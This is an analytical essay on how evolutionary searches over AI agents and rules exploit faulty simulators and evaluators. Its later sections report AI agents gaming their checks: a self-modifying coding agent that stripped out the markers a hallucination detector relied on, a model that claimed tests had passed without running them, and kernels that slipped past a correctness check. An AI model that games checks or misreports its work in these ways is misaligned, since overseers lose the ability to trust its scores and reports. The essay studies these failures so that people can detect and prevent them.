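# What evolved agents exploiting simulation bugs reveal about searching over AI norms

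## How rules for AI agents can be searched for, and what a simulator exploit is

Evolutionary search is a family of methods in which a program generates many varied candidate designs, scores each one, and builds new candidates from those that scored well. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) lists antennas that NASA flew to space and patentable electronic circuits among the products of such methods. The scoring usually takes place in a simulation, because simulations are cheap and fast, and high scorers sometimes depend on faults in the simulation. When Karl Sims bred virtual swimming creatures in the 1990s, some of them sped through the water by twitching small body parts, which made errors in the physics code accumulate and give them extra energy. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) includes this case in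 a collection of 32 such surprises.

In 2026 researchers began to use the same kind of search to write rules for groups of AI agents, meaning language models that act in an environment through a series of actions. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito et al., 2026) describes a search that evolved seven rules for six such agents in a small grid world. Under the highest-priority rule, "Deposit First", an agent carrying something its team needs must hand it in at once. The search kept this rule because it raised a score, which is also why Sims's search kept the twitching. Reading the rule does not show whether it would do any good outside the grid, even though it sounds like sensible advice.

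### The search loop

Evolution can happen in any medium that allows copying, variation among the copies, and selection. A computer program can supply all of them. Take the design of a walking robot, an example that Lehman and colleagues use:

1. Start with a candidate, which is a description of a possible solution, such as the settings of the robot's controller.
2. Run the candidate in a simulation.
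3. Turn its behaviour into a number. The formula that does this is the fitness function; here it could be the distance the robot covers before it falls.
4. Select parents, favouring candidates with high scores.
5. Make new candidates from the parents. The step that does this is the mutation operator. In older work it changes a copy of the parent at random, and many programs also splice two parents together. Then return to step 2.

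The search gets each candidate's score from the simulation but has no access to the function that determines it, which Mouret and Clune call "black box" optimization. The search is therefore as likely to select a robot that covers ten metres through a bug as one that walks ten metres, and the next generation will contain variations on both.

### When the candidate is a written set of rules

A norm is a rule of behaviour that agents in a group are supposed to follow. In the 2026 experiments, a constitution is a written set of norms that the experimenters place in the prompts of language-model agents. Each rule has a short name, guidance in plain language and a priority level, and when two rules apply, the agent should follow the one with higher priority. The word comes from Constitutional AI, a method in which developers train a single model on written principles. Evolved constitutions involve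 no training, because the agents read the rules in their prompts.

The loop keeps its shape. In the set-up of Kumar and colleagues, a language model receives a parent constitution together with its score, its productivity and its conflict rate. The prompt asks for an improved version and suggests some things to consider: whether the rules are specific enough, whether their order is right, whether agents are wasting turns. Six agents then play a 40-turn game under the new constitution, and play it a second time, and the average of the two games is the new constitution's score. The fitness function is the Stability Score:

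S = max(0, 0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict)

Productivity measures how far the teams got with their building projects, survival is the share of agents still alive at the end, and conflict counts attacks and thefts. Thirty rounds on three populations, with two games per candidate, come to about 180 games, which is a very small search. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a search over mathematical programs that used about a million samples from a language model.

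The larger change is in the mutation operator. Random edits to code or prose nearly always break it. *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) compared random mutation with a small language model that had learned from human code edits. Each had to repair a short function containing up to five bugs in a single mutation. With all five bugs present, random mutation produced no working version in 100,000 tries, while the language model produced some because it could make several matching changes at once. Edits to ordinary language also seem to be less disruptive. *ELMER* (Siper, Khalifa and Togelius, 2026) evolved plain-language descriptions of a policy, which a model then turned into programs, and found that edits to the language preserved more of the parent's fitness when the change in behaviour was small to moderate.

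A language model's edits are fluent but tend to resemble each other. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had a model rewrite a small program 300 times in a row, with no selection, accepting every valid result. The median chain passed through about 10 distinct program structures, compared with about 143 for random mutation from the same starting programs. The wording of the prompt had a large effect that was hard to predict. A request for "exploratory modifications" led to 140 structures on average, and a request for "a small mutation" led to 1.7. The choice of model also mattered, with results ranging from 1 structure to 225. These figures do not carry over to constitutions, because the programs were in a tiny artificial language and selection may make a search more varied. Still, ninety rewrites of a constitution by one model may cover only a few kinds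 of rule set, in which case the winner is only the best of those few.

Random mutation does not take the score into account, so an exploit has to arise by chance before selection can favour it. A language model that is given the score and asked to raise it can write candidates aimed at a higher score. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports a "cheating phenomenon" in AlphaEvolve, a search system of this type, which sometimes exploited loopholes in the problem set-up instead of finding genuine solutions.

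Norms can also evolve without a search over texts. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method called Evolutionary Agent, in which norms change inside a simulated society and the experimenters constrain the process without intervening at each step. The survey also includes the term "metanorm" from the older literature on evolving norms. A metanorm is a norm about enforcement, such as punishing those who fail to punish rule-breakers.

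### Archives, islands and deceptive landscapes

A search that always mutates its current best candidate soon stagnates. *RankEvolve* (2026), which evolves document-retrieval algorithms, gives this as the reason for keeping a more varied set of candidates to mutate. There are two common ways to maintain that variety.

MAP-Elites, an algorithm by Mouret and Clune, keeps an archive of candidates in a grid. The user picks a few features, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides each into ranges, so that every combination of ranges is a cell. The algorithm picks an occupied cell at random, mutates the candidate in it and simulates the result. The new candidate goes into the cell that matches its height and weight if that cell is empty or if it scores higher than the candidate already there. If the score is speed, the archive fills up with the fastest tall, heavy robot, the fastest short,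 light one, and so on. A mediocre candidate stays in the archive if it is the best in its cell, and its descendants may later outscore the best candidates in other cells.

Islands are separate populations that evolve side by side and occasionally exchange members. Kumar and colleagues ran three islands of ten constitutions each, and every five rounds the top two on each island migrated to the next. FunSearch periodically deletes the worse half of its islands and restarts each from a copy of a good program on a surviving island. OpenEvolve, the open-source tool behind the evolved constitutions, combines islands with grids. According to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), a new candidate normally stays on its parent's island and competes for a cell in that island's own grid.

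The variety an archive protects depends on the features that define its cells. The constitution search used an eight-by-eight grid whose axes were the number of rules and the score, so two seven-rule constitutions with similar scores would compete for one cell even if one relied on honest reports and the other on bluffing. Researchers call a search open-ended when it keeps producing new kinds of candidates instead of converging on one optimum. An archive can help with that, but it is not enough by itself. The constitution search kept an archive, yet it stopped after thirty rounds and returned a single winner.

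Both devices are meant to help with what the field calls deception, and here the vocabulary is treacherous. Picture every possible candidate as a place on a map and its fitness as the height of the ground. On some of these fitness landscapes the uphill path ends on a minor hill, and the way to the summit leads down through a valley of poor scores. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call such a problem deceptive, because the objective points the search in the wrong direction. Their illustration is a finger trap, the woven tube that tightens when one pulls: the only way out begins by pushing the fingers further in. (David Goldberg's original definition, from 1987, was narrower. It covered problems in which small pieces that score well do not combine into the best whole.)

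A deceptive landscape does not imply deceptive norms, which are norms that direct agents to mislead other agents, users or evaluators, such as "tell the other team that the quarry is empty". A search on a deceptive landscape may return honest rules, and any simple search may find a deceptive norm if scores rise smoothly toward it. Archives and islands help a search get past minor peaks in the score, but they do not correct wrong scores, and a search that covers a wider range of rules has more chances to find rules that are scored wrongly.

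### Exploits and brittle norms

A simulator exploit is behaviour that scores well only because of a bug or simplification in the simulator or its scoring code. The twitching swimmers are a clear case, since their twitching would not propel them in real water. Reward hacking is a broader term for scoring well on the stated objective while failing its purpose, whether or not there is a bug. Sims also scored land creatures on their average speed over the ground, hoping for walkers, and got tall, rigid bodies that fell over. The simulated gravity was working properly, and falling gave these bodies a high average speed.

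A brittle norm works in the conditions in which the search selected it and fails when they change. A norm can be brittle without exploiting anything. For example, "drive on the left" is good advice in Britain but not in France. A deceptive norm isn't necessarily brittle either. A norm of lying might keep working across many settings, which would make it more dangerous than one that soon stopped working.

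### Three sources of failure

An evolved rule set can perform worse than its score suggested if the search tested it on too few runs. Language-model agents behave differently each time, so every score is partly luck, and a search that keeps the top scorer tends to keep a lucky one. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. The best constitution that Kumar and colleagues evolved scored 0.577 during the search and averaged 0.556 over ten runs. That gap is small, but it generally grows with the noise in the scores and the number of candidates. Averaging over K runs reduces the noise only by a factor of √K, so scoring on two runs leaves about 70% of it.

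A different failure occurs when the simulator differs from the setting where the rules are used, a difference roboticists call the reality gap. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) evolved rules for a game in which contributions to a common pool grew by half. When the game was changed so that contributions shrank by a quarter, the rules still made agents contribute, and they ranked last of the three methods compared.

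Lastly, the score may not match what people want. The Stability Score subtracts points for attacks and thefts but has no term for honesty, so a constitution that raised output by having one team lie to the other would score higher, with no penalty for the lying.

These problems should be kept separate because fixing one doesn't fix the others. Rerunning the same simulation will expose a lucky score, but it won't expose the swimmers, because the bug is present in every run. Testing the candidate in a changed or more faithful setting can expose the swimmers and the pool rules. It will not expose a constitution that leads agents to lie if lying also raises the score in the new setting. To catch that, someone has to look at what the agents do and judge it by a standard other than the score. Simulator exploits can involve either of these last two problems, since a bug in the simulated physics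 makes the simulator differ from the world, while a bug in the scoring code makes the score differ from what its author meant to measure.

### What case reports, theory and experiments can show

The 2018 collection by Lehman and colleagues is good evidence that the exploits happened, because it rests on first-hand accounts by the researchers involved. It isn't evidence of how often they happen. The organizers asked for anecdotes on the field's mailing lists, received more than 90, and printed 32 as a "greatest hits" selection, but nobody counted the searches that went as planned.

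Theory can show, without an experiment, when a failure must happen if certain assumptions hold. For example, if scores contain independent noise and the search picks the highest-scoring of several equally good candidates, the winner's score will be too high on average. This doesn't establish whether a given simulation meets the assumptions, or whether the excess is large enough to matter.

Measuring how large an effect is takes experiments, and their results hold for the setting in which they were run. Niranjani and colleagues ran 180 simulations, each with six agents, using a single language model throughout, and they make no claims about real-world deployment. They repeated each condition ten times with different random draws, but in the evolved condition, all ten repeats of a given game used the same constitution. The spread of those results therefore reflects random variation under one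 set of rules and leaves out variation between searches, since a second search might have returned different rules with different weaknesses.

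## Case reports: evolved programs that exploited their simulators

For decades, researchers who evolve programs shared stories about exploits by word of mouth, in their labs and as comic relief in conference talks. The 2018 collection was an attempt to record those stories before people forgot them. Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Dusan Misevic organized it and gave co-authorship to everyone behind the accounts they selected. The journal *Artificial Life* published the final version in 2020.

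Lehman and colleagues blame the earlier lack of published reports on the way scientists publish. Many researchers think surprise is too subjective to belong in a paper. The exploit was usually irrelevant to the research question or made it harder to answer. Convention also favours reporting only the final, successful experiments, and reviewers often penalise authors who depart from it. So a researcher who found an exploit would typically fix the bug, run the search again and publish the later run. If papers on evolved norms follow the same convention, a search reported without exploits may still have had them in its early runs.

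Much of the collection covers clever solutions that worked and parallels with biology rather than exploits. The exploits come under two headings, "unintended debugging" and "misspecified fitness functions". Lehman and colleagues had called the second "selection gone wild" in the preprint. Sorting the cases by the part that failed makes it easier to see which could have a counterpart in a simulated society.

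### Physics

A physics simulator moves time forward in small steps. Karl Sims evolved his twitching swimmers in a simulator that used Euler's method, the simplest way to compute each step. This method calculates movement as if speed and acceleration stayed constant until the end of the step. They actually change during the step, so the result is slightly off each time.

A weight on a spring shows how these errors can add energy. Let the mass and the stiffness of the spring both be 1, so that at a distance x from the resting point the acceleration is −x. The energy is ½(x² + v²), where v is the speed, and in a frictionless world it never changes. With a time step h, Euler's method gives:

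new x = x + hv

new v = v − hx

Squaring and adding these shows that the new energy is (1 + h²) times the old energy. Suppose the weight starts at x = 1 and v = 0, with energy 0.5, and h is 0.1. After one step x is still 1, v is −0.1 and the energy is 0.505. After two steps x is 0.99, v is −0.2 and the energy is 0.51005. The energy grows by only 1% per step, but a full swing takes about 63 steps, and by then the weight has 87% more energy than it started with.

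The error depends strongly on speed. If a stiffer spring makes the weight swing ω times as fast, the energy grows by a factor of 1 + (hω)² at each step. At ten times the speed, with the same h, the energy doubles at every step. Sims's more complicated creatures showed the same pattern. According to Lehman and colleagues, Euler's method worked well for typical motion, but errors accumulated during fast motion like that of the twitching parts. Sims's jumping creatures benefited from a different bug, in the collision code. When two corners of a creature's own body touched in a certain way, the error threw the creature into the air.

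In later work on soft robots by Nick Cheney and others, the number of cells in a candidate affected how accurately it was simulated. To save computing time, the simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The search produced robots with only a few cells, and during the long steps their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells back up with a corrective force, which gave the robots extra energy to vibrate across the floor. The researchers raised the minimum body size, increased the damping on contact with the ground and adjusted the calculation of the time step.

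Sims's falling creatures show a flaw in the score rather than in the simulator, since toppling counted as speed. Some somersaulted to travel further. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before rewarding its motion.

Peter Krcah had more trouble with a similar problem when he bred creatures to jump. He first scored them on the greatest height that their centre of gravity reached. This produced some real jumpers, about 15 cm tall, that got about 7 cm off the ground, but it also occasionally produced a tall tower that stood still. Krcah therefore changed the score to the height reached by whichever block had started lowest, and some of the scores went up nearly tenfold. The new high scorers had a heavy head on a long pole. They kicked off, fell head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air without jumping.

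William Punch worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The fitness function was the physicists' well-vetted model of the forces between the atoms. The search placed every atom at the same point in space. The physicists patched the model to forbid this, but the next search returned results that broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. They had presumably checked their model on arrangements that can exist, but the search was not limited to those. The designer of a simulated society faces much the same problem, because designers naturally check a simulation on the behaviour they expect from its members.

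### Arithmetic, test code and opponents

In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved control software for the equipment that stops aircraft when they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks onto a cable attached to two drums, and the software sets how much pressure to put on the drums. A good solution stops the aircraft quickly with little mechanical stress. Feldt expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he looked at the simulator. Some of the programs were creating forces too large for the computer to store, and the stored number rolled over to zero, as an old car's odometer does after its highest reading. Because zero force meant no stress, programs that could have torn the aircraft apart got a perfect score.

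GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs, exploited flaws in its test code. It scores each candidate on the number of tests it passes. For a program that was supposed to sort numbers, the tests checked only whether the numbers in the output were in order, so GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which has no numbers out of order. In another project, the researchers limited how much processor time a candidate could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, because sleeping uses no processor time.

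A further experiment scored candidates by comparing their output with correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly received perfect scores although they were still plainly broken. One candidate had deleted the answer files when it ran, and with the files missing, the scoring code gave every program full marks. This is more serious than the empty list, which gave a high score only to programs that returned it, because selection could no longer favour better candidates. Lehman and colleagues report that in all the GenProg cases, changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviours eventually led to properly repaired programs.

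Evolved programs can also exploit the order of the test items. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that could learn during their lifetime which objects were food and which were poison. Some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. The experimenters had always alternated food and poison, so a network could get everything right by eating every second item. Randomizing the order solved the problem. A norm of "eat every second item" would work perfectly during selection but could be fatal afterwards if food and poison stopped alternating.

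Evolved programs can also exploit weaknesses in their opponents. In a graduate course that Risto Miikkulainen taught in 1997, students entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One entry was an evolved neural network whose output format allowed it to choose squares very far away. It won many games by making such a move at the start. The other programs expanded their picture of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit. The wins were valid under the tournament rules, but they depended on a weakness in those particular opponents. Similarly, a constitution that a search tests against one fixed set of agents could score well because of weaknesses in those agents, and no one could tell this from the score alone.

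### The organisms that played dead

Charles Ofria's case comes closest to deception, and it involved no fitness function. He worked with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves inside a computer. Organisms that copied themselves faster left more descendants, and they could speed up by performing certain tasks, which let them execute their code faster. Ofria wanted to study how organisms become robust to harmful mutations when mutations are frequent. Gains in copying speed would have obscured this effect, so he tried to block them.

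Every time a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment. It eliminated the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent, and otherwise left it in the population. This should have stopped copying rates from improving, and at first they stayed constant, but later they began to rise.

Ofria eventually found that he had been giving the organisms the same inputs in every test. Some had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. They seemed not to reproduce at all in the test, so the system let them through, and in the main environment they copied themselves faster than before.

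Chance mutation and selection are enough to explain this, without any foresight. A random mutation can speed up copying everywhere, or on all inputs except the ones in the test. Ofria's filter removed only the organisms that were fast in the test, so those with the conditional mutation survived and outbred their neighbours.

Ofria next changed the test so that its inputs had the same random distribution as those in the main environment. This helped, but copying rates still went up. Organisms evolved to perform the useful tasks only some of the time. One that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of getting through the test.

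Some invented numbers show why this can pay. Suppose that performing the task half the time makes an organism copy itself 1.5 times as fast on average. Of 100 such mutants, 50 survive the test. In the time that 100 ordinary organisms take to double twice, reaching 400, the 50 survivors double three times and also reach 400. After that they are ahead. (This ignores further mutations, each of which would bring another test.)

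The fix that finally worked was to track copying rates along each line of descent and, during the run, eliminate any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. This probably worked because organisms no longer went through a separate test in which they could behave differently.

The organisms seemed deceptive because they had an ability that would have got them eliminated, did not show it under examination, and used it afterwards. But they were short programs with no idea of Ofria or his beliefs. They behaved differently under examination because it had removed everything that behaved the same way in both places, not because they chose to, as a human cheat does. A search over norms could therefore arrive at a misleading rule even if no model that wrote or followed the rule wanted to mislead.

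In Ofria's system, fast copying was an advantage in the main environment but fatal in the test. The constitution search by Kumar and colleagues had a single score and no separate filter, so a constitution whose agents "played dead" during evaluation would have scored badly. A similar risk would arise if someone added a filter, such as a trial run that rejects any constitution whose agents lie, while the main score still rewarded the results of lying. Constitutions whose agents lied only outside the trial would then have an advantage.

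*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the 2018 collection, compares Ofria's organisms with Claude 3 Opus, a language model that Anthropic tested in 2024. The model had to find a sentence about pizza toppings in a pile of unrelated documents. It found the sentence and added that someone might have put it there to test whether it was paying attention. Claude still answered the question, whereas the organisms changed their behaviour. Reading a system's stated reasoning could catch a case like Claude's, but Ofria's organisms didn't state any.

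### Later cases, 2018–2019

Similar exploits turned up in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns gradually through trial, error and reward instead of through the breeding of many candidates. In the best-known example, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), two teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek in an arena with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders received +1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, the seekers received the opposite, and neither team was rewarded directly for using the boxes or ramps.

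After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. By about 100 million, the seekers were using ramps to get over the walls, and by about 110 million, the hiders were moving the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there. The researchers thought this would be the last stage, but by 380 million games the seekers were bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing onto the box and riding it to the shelter. This worked because agents could apply a force to themselves even when they weren't touching the ground, so an agent standing on a box and holding on to it could drive it around. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before they built anything.

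In early versions the arena had no edge, and Dharna and colleagues report that the hiders picked up a wall and ran backwards forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers enclosed the space and added a penalty for going too far outside it. Hiders also learned to push a ramp into a corner at the right angle to send it through the wall and out of the game. In its account of the project, OpenAI says it had not known its environment supported some of the strategies.

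Box surfing had not appeared after 200 million games of training, so a short search without exploits is weak evidence that the simulator has none. By this standard, the 180 or so games in the constitution search barely test for exploits. But the number of games is a poor guide when the agents already know a lot. *AgentGarten* (2026) returned to hide-and-seek with a pretrained agent, in a version with one hider and one seeker, and reports strategies that mirror the main milestones of the 2019 study, which the agents reached quickly because they did not start from nothing. Language models that write or follow norms have a similar head start and may need far fewer games to find a flaw.

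Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues about another case, involving small battles in the computer game StarCraft II. His team saw rewards going up and thought the agents were learning to fight. When the researchers watched the games, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled them. The game's built-in AI, a fairly competent fighter, then took over. The researchers changed the boundary so that the built-in AI could no longer intervene.

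The later case most relevant to norms is probably a 2018 experiment by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, because its simulator was itself a neural network. They trained the network to predict what happens next in the shooting game Doom, then used an evolutionary algorithm to develop a small controller that played inside the network's predictions. In some runs, the controller moved in ways that stopped the monsters from ever firing. Even when a fireball began to form, the controller's movements made it disappear. This trick doesn't work in the actual game. The network predicted badly in situations unlike its training data, and the search had found a controller whose movements led to those situations.

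Simulations of language-model agents partly resemble this case, since a trained model determines how each agent reacts. If the model makes the agents unusually trusting, a rule that relies on trust will score well but may fail among agents that are harder to fool. The comparison is imperfect because Ha and Schmidhuber's controller had access to the internal state of the network that simulated its world, which made exploits easier to find. A constitution can influence the agents only through the text they read.

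### What the anecdotes can support

Lehman and colleagues conclude from the number and variety of their stories that surprise is common in digital evolution. That may well be true, but the stories can't establish it without a count of the searches that went as planned. A call for surprising stories attracts the most striking ones, while the publishing habits that hid these cases have surely hidden many others. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers on how often they are surprised, though this too would depend on self-reports.

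The sequel has the same limits. It contains 26 anecdotes, 16 of them new, and its call for submissions asked especially for behaviour that could be seen as unsafe. The organizers also approached some researchers directly, including people who had told them a good story at a conference. The collection is useful evidence that exploits continued as methods changed, but it gives no better idea of how often they occur.

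The recurrence of similar exploits across different algorithms is more informative than the number of reported cases. In 2015 Antoine Cully and others used MAP-Elites to search for walking styles covering every combination of how often each of a six-legged robot's feet touched the ground. They thought walking without any foot touching the ground was impossible, but the search found a way for the robot to flip over and walk on its elbows. Dharna and colleagues add that a different algorithm later produced a simulated humanoid that slid along on its hips with its feet in the air, and that close variants of Sims's falling bodies appeared in reinforcement learning. They argue that the problem is not specific to one optimization method. This inference is reasonable, and it suggests that replacing random mutation with a language model is unlikely to remove exploits by itself. However, all of these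 examples involve simulated bodies, so they are weaker evidence about written rules.

Many of the bugs were easy to fix. Shuffling the food and poison took one change, and so did letting Sims's creatures settle before scoring started. The first repair sometimes failed, as it did with Krcah's jumpers, the carbon atoms and Ofria's organisms, but even Ofria eventually found one that worked. Exploits can therefore be seen as an ordinary part of debugging. Feldt drew that lesson from his aircraft problem and went on to propose using evolution to test software. Evolution can find bugs that people miss. When researchers at the University of Freiburg evolved players for the Atari game Q*bert, one player raised the record score from about 24,000 to nearly a million by exploiting a bug that the game's original developers had not known about after decades of play.

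Somebody has to notice an exploit before anyone can fix it, and in most of these cases noticing was easy. Feldt's scores were too good and came too soon, and Krcah's creatures looked ridiculous on video. An evolved lens system met its formal specification but included a lens more than 20 metres thick. Sometimes it took an expert to see the problem. Marc Schoenauer and colleagues evolved models of underground rock layers that scored very well on a standard geological criterion, but a specialist dismissed them at a glance. An evolved norm is a sentence in ordinary language that usually sounds sensible, and there may be no specialist who can tell from reading it that it works only because of a quirk in the simulation. The collection includes only exploits that people noticed, so it probably makes exploits look easier to notice than they are.

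A strange result can also be a valid solution. Babak Hodjat evolved a set of rules for forwarding one of several input signals, and the solutions seemed to contain too few rules to do the job. He and his colleagues suspected a bug, tested a solution on every possible input and found that it was right every time. It needed fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the system evaluated them. A norm can't be tested exhaustively like this, because it has to work in more situations than anyone can list.

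Some valid solutions resemble brittle norms more closely than the exploits do. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a real, reconfigurable chip to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. After 5,000 generations the circuit did this perfectly, but it worked only at the temperature of the lab and relied on manufacturing peculiarities of that chip. The experiment used no simulator, and the score measured the right thing. But the search had tested the circuit in only one place, so nothing favoured a design that would work elsewhere.

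Evolved deception can also be a legitimate solution. Sara Mitri and others evolved groups of small robots, some real and some simulated, that had to find food and avoid poison and could signal with a blue light. In some experiments, the robots came to treat blue light as a sign of food, and competing robots then evolved to light up next to the poison. In others, where competition put robots that revealed the food at a disadvantage, some still lit up after finding it but drove behind the food so that the others could not see the light. Lehman and colleagues rightly list these results among the legitimate solutions, because the misleading signals worked on the other robots and did not depend on a bug.

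## Case reports: searches run by language models that exploited their evaluators

In the older cases, random mutation produced an exploit and selection kept it. A language model that rewrites programs can read the program it is changing, and it was trained on a vast amount of human code, most of which solves its task as intended. This could help it find an exploit sooner or make it more likely to write an ordinary solution. Both have happened in the searches reported since 2025, often within a single project.

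### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical AI that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are infeasible, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with a test on a benchmark.

Their system evolves coding agents. Each agent consists of a language model and the program around it, which supplies the prompts and tools and organizes the work. The search changes only the program. It starts with one simple agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files, and then repeats these steps:

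1. Pick a parent from the archive. An agent's chances rise with its score and fall with the number of working children it already has, but they never reach zero.
2. Have the parent read the logs of its own attempts at the benchmark and propose one new feature.
3. Have the parent write that feature into its own code, which produces the child.
4. Test the child on 10 tasks, and on 50 more if it can still edit code. The strongest agents face 200.
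5. Add the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored badly.

The main run used SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks from real Python projects, and took about two weeks to complete 80 iterations. The starting agent solved 20.0% of the tasks and the best evolved agent solved 50.0%. The best agent's new features were ordinary engineering improvements. It could replace a single passage instead of overwriting a whole file, and it made several attempts at a task and had a model choose among them. Performance dipped twice along its line of descent. A version of the search that kept no archive and always built on the latest working agent did worse.

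A higher score on SWE-bench doesn't by itself show that the agent had become a better programmer, because the search selected for that score. Zhang and colleagues also tested the best agent on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages that the search hadn't used. It solved 28.9% of the tasks, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. An agent evolved on Polyglot itself reached 30.7%, only 1.8 points more. Tricks that worked only on SWE-bench's tests would not have raised the Polyglot score.

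The researchers also swapped the language model inside the agent. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the search had not used, the evolved program solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks and the original program solved 19.0%, so the gain did not depend on one model. The result is weaker evidence against exploits, because a flaw in the benchmark would remain after the swap.

Transfer in the other direction was much weaker. The agent evolved on Polyglot solved 24.5% of SWE-bench tasks, only 4.5 points more than the starting agent. Specialization, which Zhang and colleagues expect, could explain this without any cheating, since most Polyglot tasks involve writing one file from scratch, while SWE-bench tasks may require changes to several existing files. The Polyglot run also gives an idea of how much selection can inflate the best agent's score. That agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used for selection but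 30.7% on the full benchmark, whereas the starting agent scored about 14% on both.

### The agent that removed the markers

In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues describe a run of the same system with a different goal. When its prompt became very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote a tool call and its result as ordinary text instead of using the tool. In one log, it reported that six tests had passed, although it had not run any.

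To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code put special markers in the log whenever it actually used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, it could earn up to 1 point for avoiding invented calls and, if it made none, up to 1 more for using tools every time it called the model. The final score was the average across tasks, so the maximum was 2. The researchers told the agents not to change the markers and hid the checking functions from them during self-modification.

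The run lasted 150 iterations and produced two agents that looked promising. One, node 96 in the archive, scored 1.67. Its ancestors had improved the records of tool use, which made invented calls easier to detect, and had then tried remedies such as deleting a reported call from the output when no tool had run. This keeps some false reports out of the output but does not stop the model from inventing calls. Zhang and colleagues consider node 96 a partial solution reached without hacking.

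Node 114 got a perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications. The second removed the markers that the check looked for and recorded tool use in a different format, so the check could no longer detect calls the model had invented. A code comment describes the change as a switch from text markers to a structured format, which looks like routine tidying. We can't tell from the edit whether the model was aiming at the check, but selection would have favoured the change either way.

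Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of hacking happened more often when the agents could see the checking functions. They give no counts, so the size of the difference is unknown. Hiding the functions did not prevent the hack because the markers were part of the agent's own code, which it could change without seeing the functions. A log kept outside the agent's control would have blocked this particular edit.

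The archive from this run contains a partial solution and a fake one, and the fake has the higher score. The Polyglot results come from the main run rather than this one, but they show that the same system, using the same kind of self-modification, can also find improvements that carry over to a different test. One exploit is therefore not a reason to reject everything a search has found, though a successful transfer test of one candidate doesn't show that the others in its archive would pass.

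### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the company Sakana AI that searches for fast kernels, which are small programs that run on a graphics processor. The kernels are written for CUDA, Nvidia's platform for such programs. Fast kernels save a lot of money in AI, and few people can write them. The system uses language models to translate an operation written in PyTorch, a standard programming library for AI, into a kernel, and then evolves faster versions. It shows the models up to five earlier kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, with measurements of how they ran, and the models generate four new ones at a time.

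The evaluator checked whether the kernel's output matched PyTorch's within a small tolerance and measured how long the kernel took. The score was PyTorch's time divided by the kernel's time. The tasks came from KernelBench, a public set of 250 operations.

In February 2025, Sakana claimed that its AI CUDA Engineer made code run 10 to 100 times faster than plain PyTorch. Outsiders could not reproduce the speed-ups, and within days the company issued a correction, quoted in the news item *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). The Twitter user @main_horse had tested the published kernels and helped to identify the problem. The search had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. In its report, the company says this happened in "a small percentage of cases" and that it has since made the evaluation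 code more robust.

The report does not explain the memory exploit in detail. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes a common hack of this type, in which the kernel does nothing and therefore runs very fast. The evaluator computes the correct answer with PyTorch and stores it in memory. If the same memory is then reused for the kernel's output, the evaluator reads the correct answer there and credits the kernel. Other submissions contained a proper kernel but never called it, and used a ready-made routine instead.

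In a later Sakana paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran their search on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times. When they excluded the tasks with exploitable flaws, the average fell to 1.49 times. Some of the kernels that exploited the flaws had appeared to be 50 to 120 times faster.

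Many of these flaws were in the tasks, so repairing the memory bug would not have removed them. In some tasks the correct outputs were so small that rounding errors could exceed them. If every correct output lies within 0.00001 of zero and the evaluator allows an error of 0.00001, a kernel that always returns zero will pass. In other tasks the output barely changed when the random inputs did, so a kernel could ignore part of its input and still pass. KernelBench also tested each task with only one input configuration, so it could pass a kernel that would fail on inputs of another shape.

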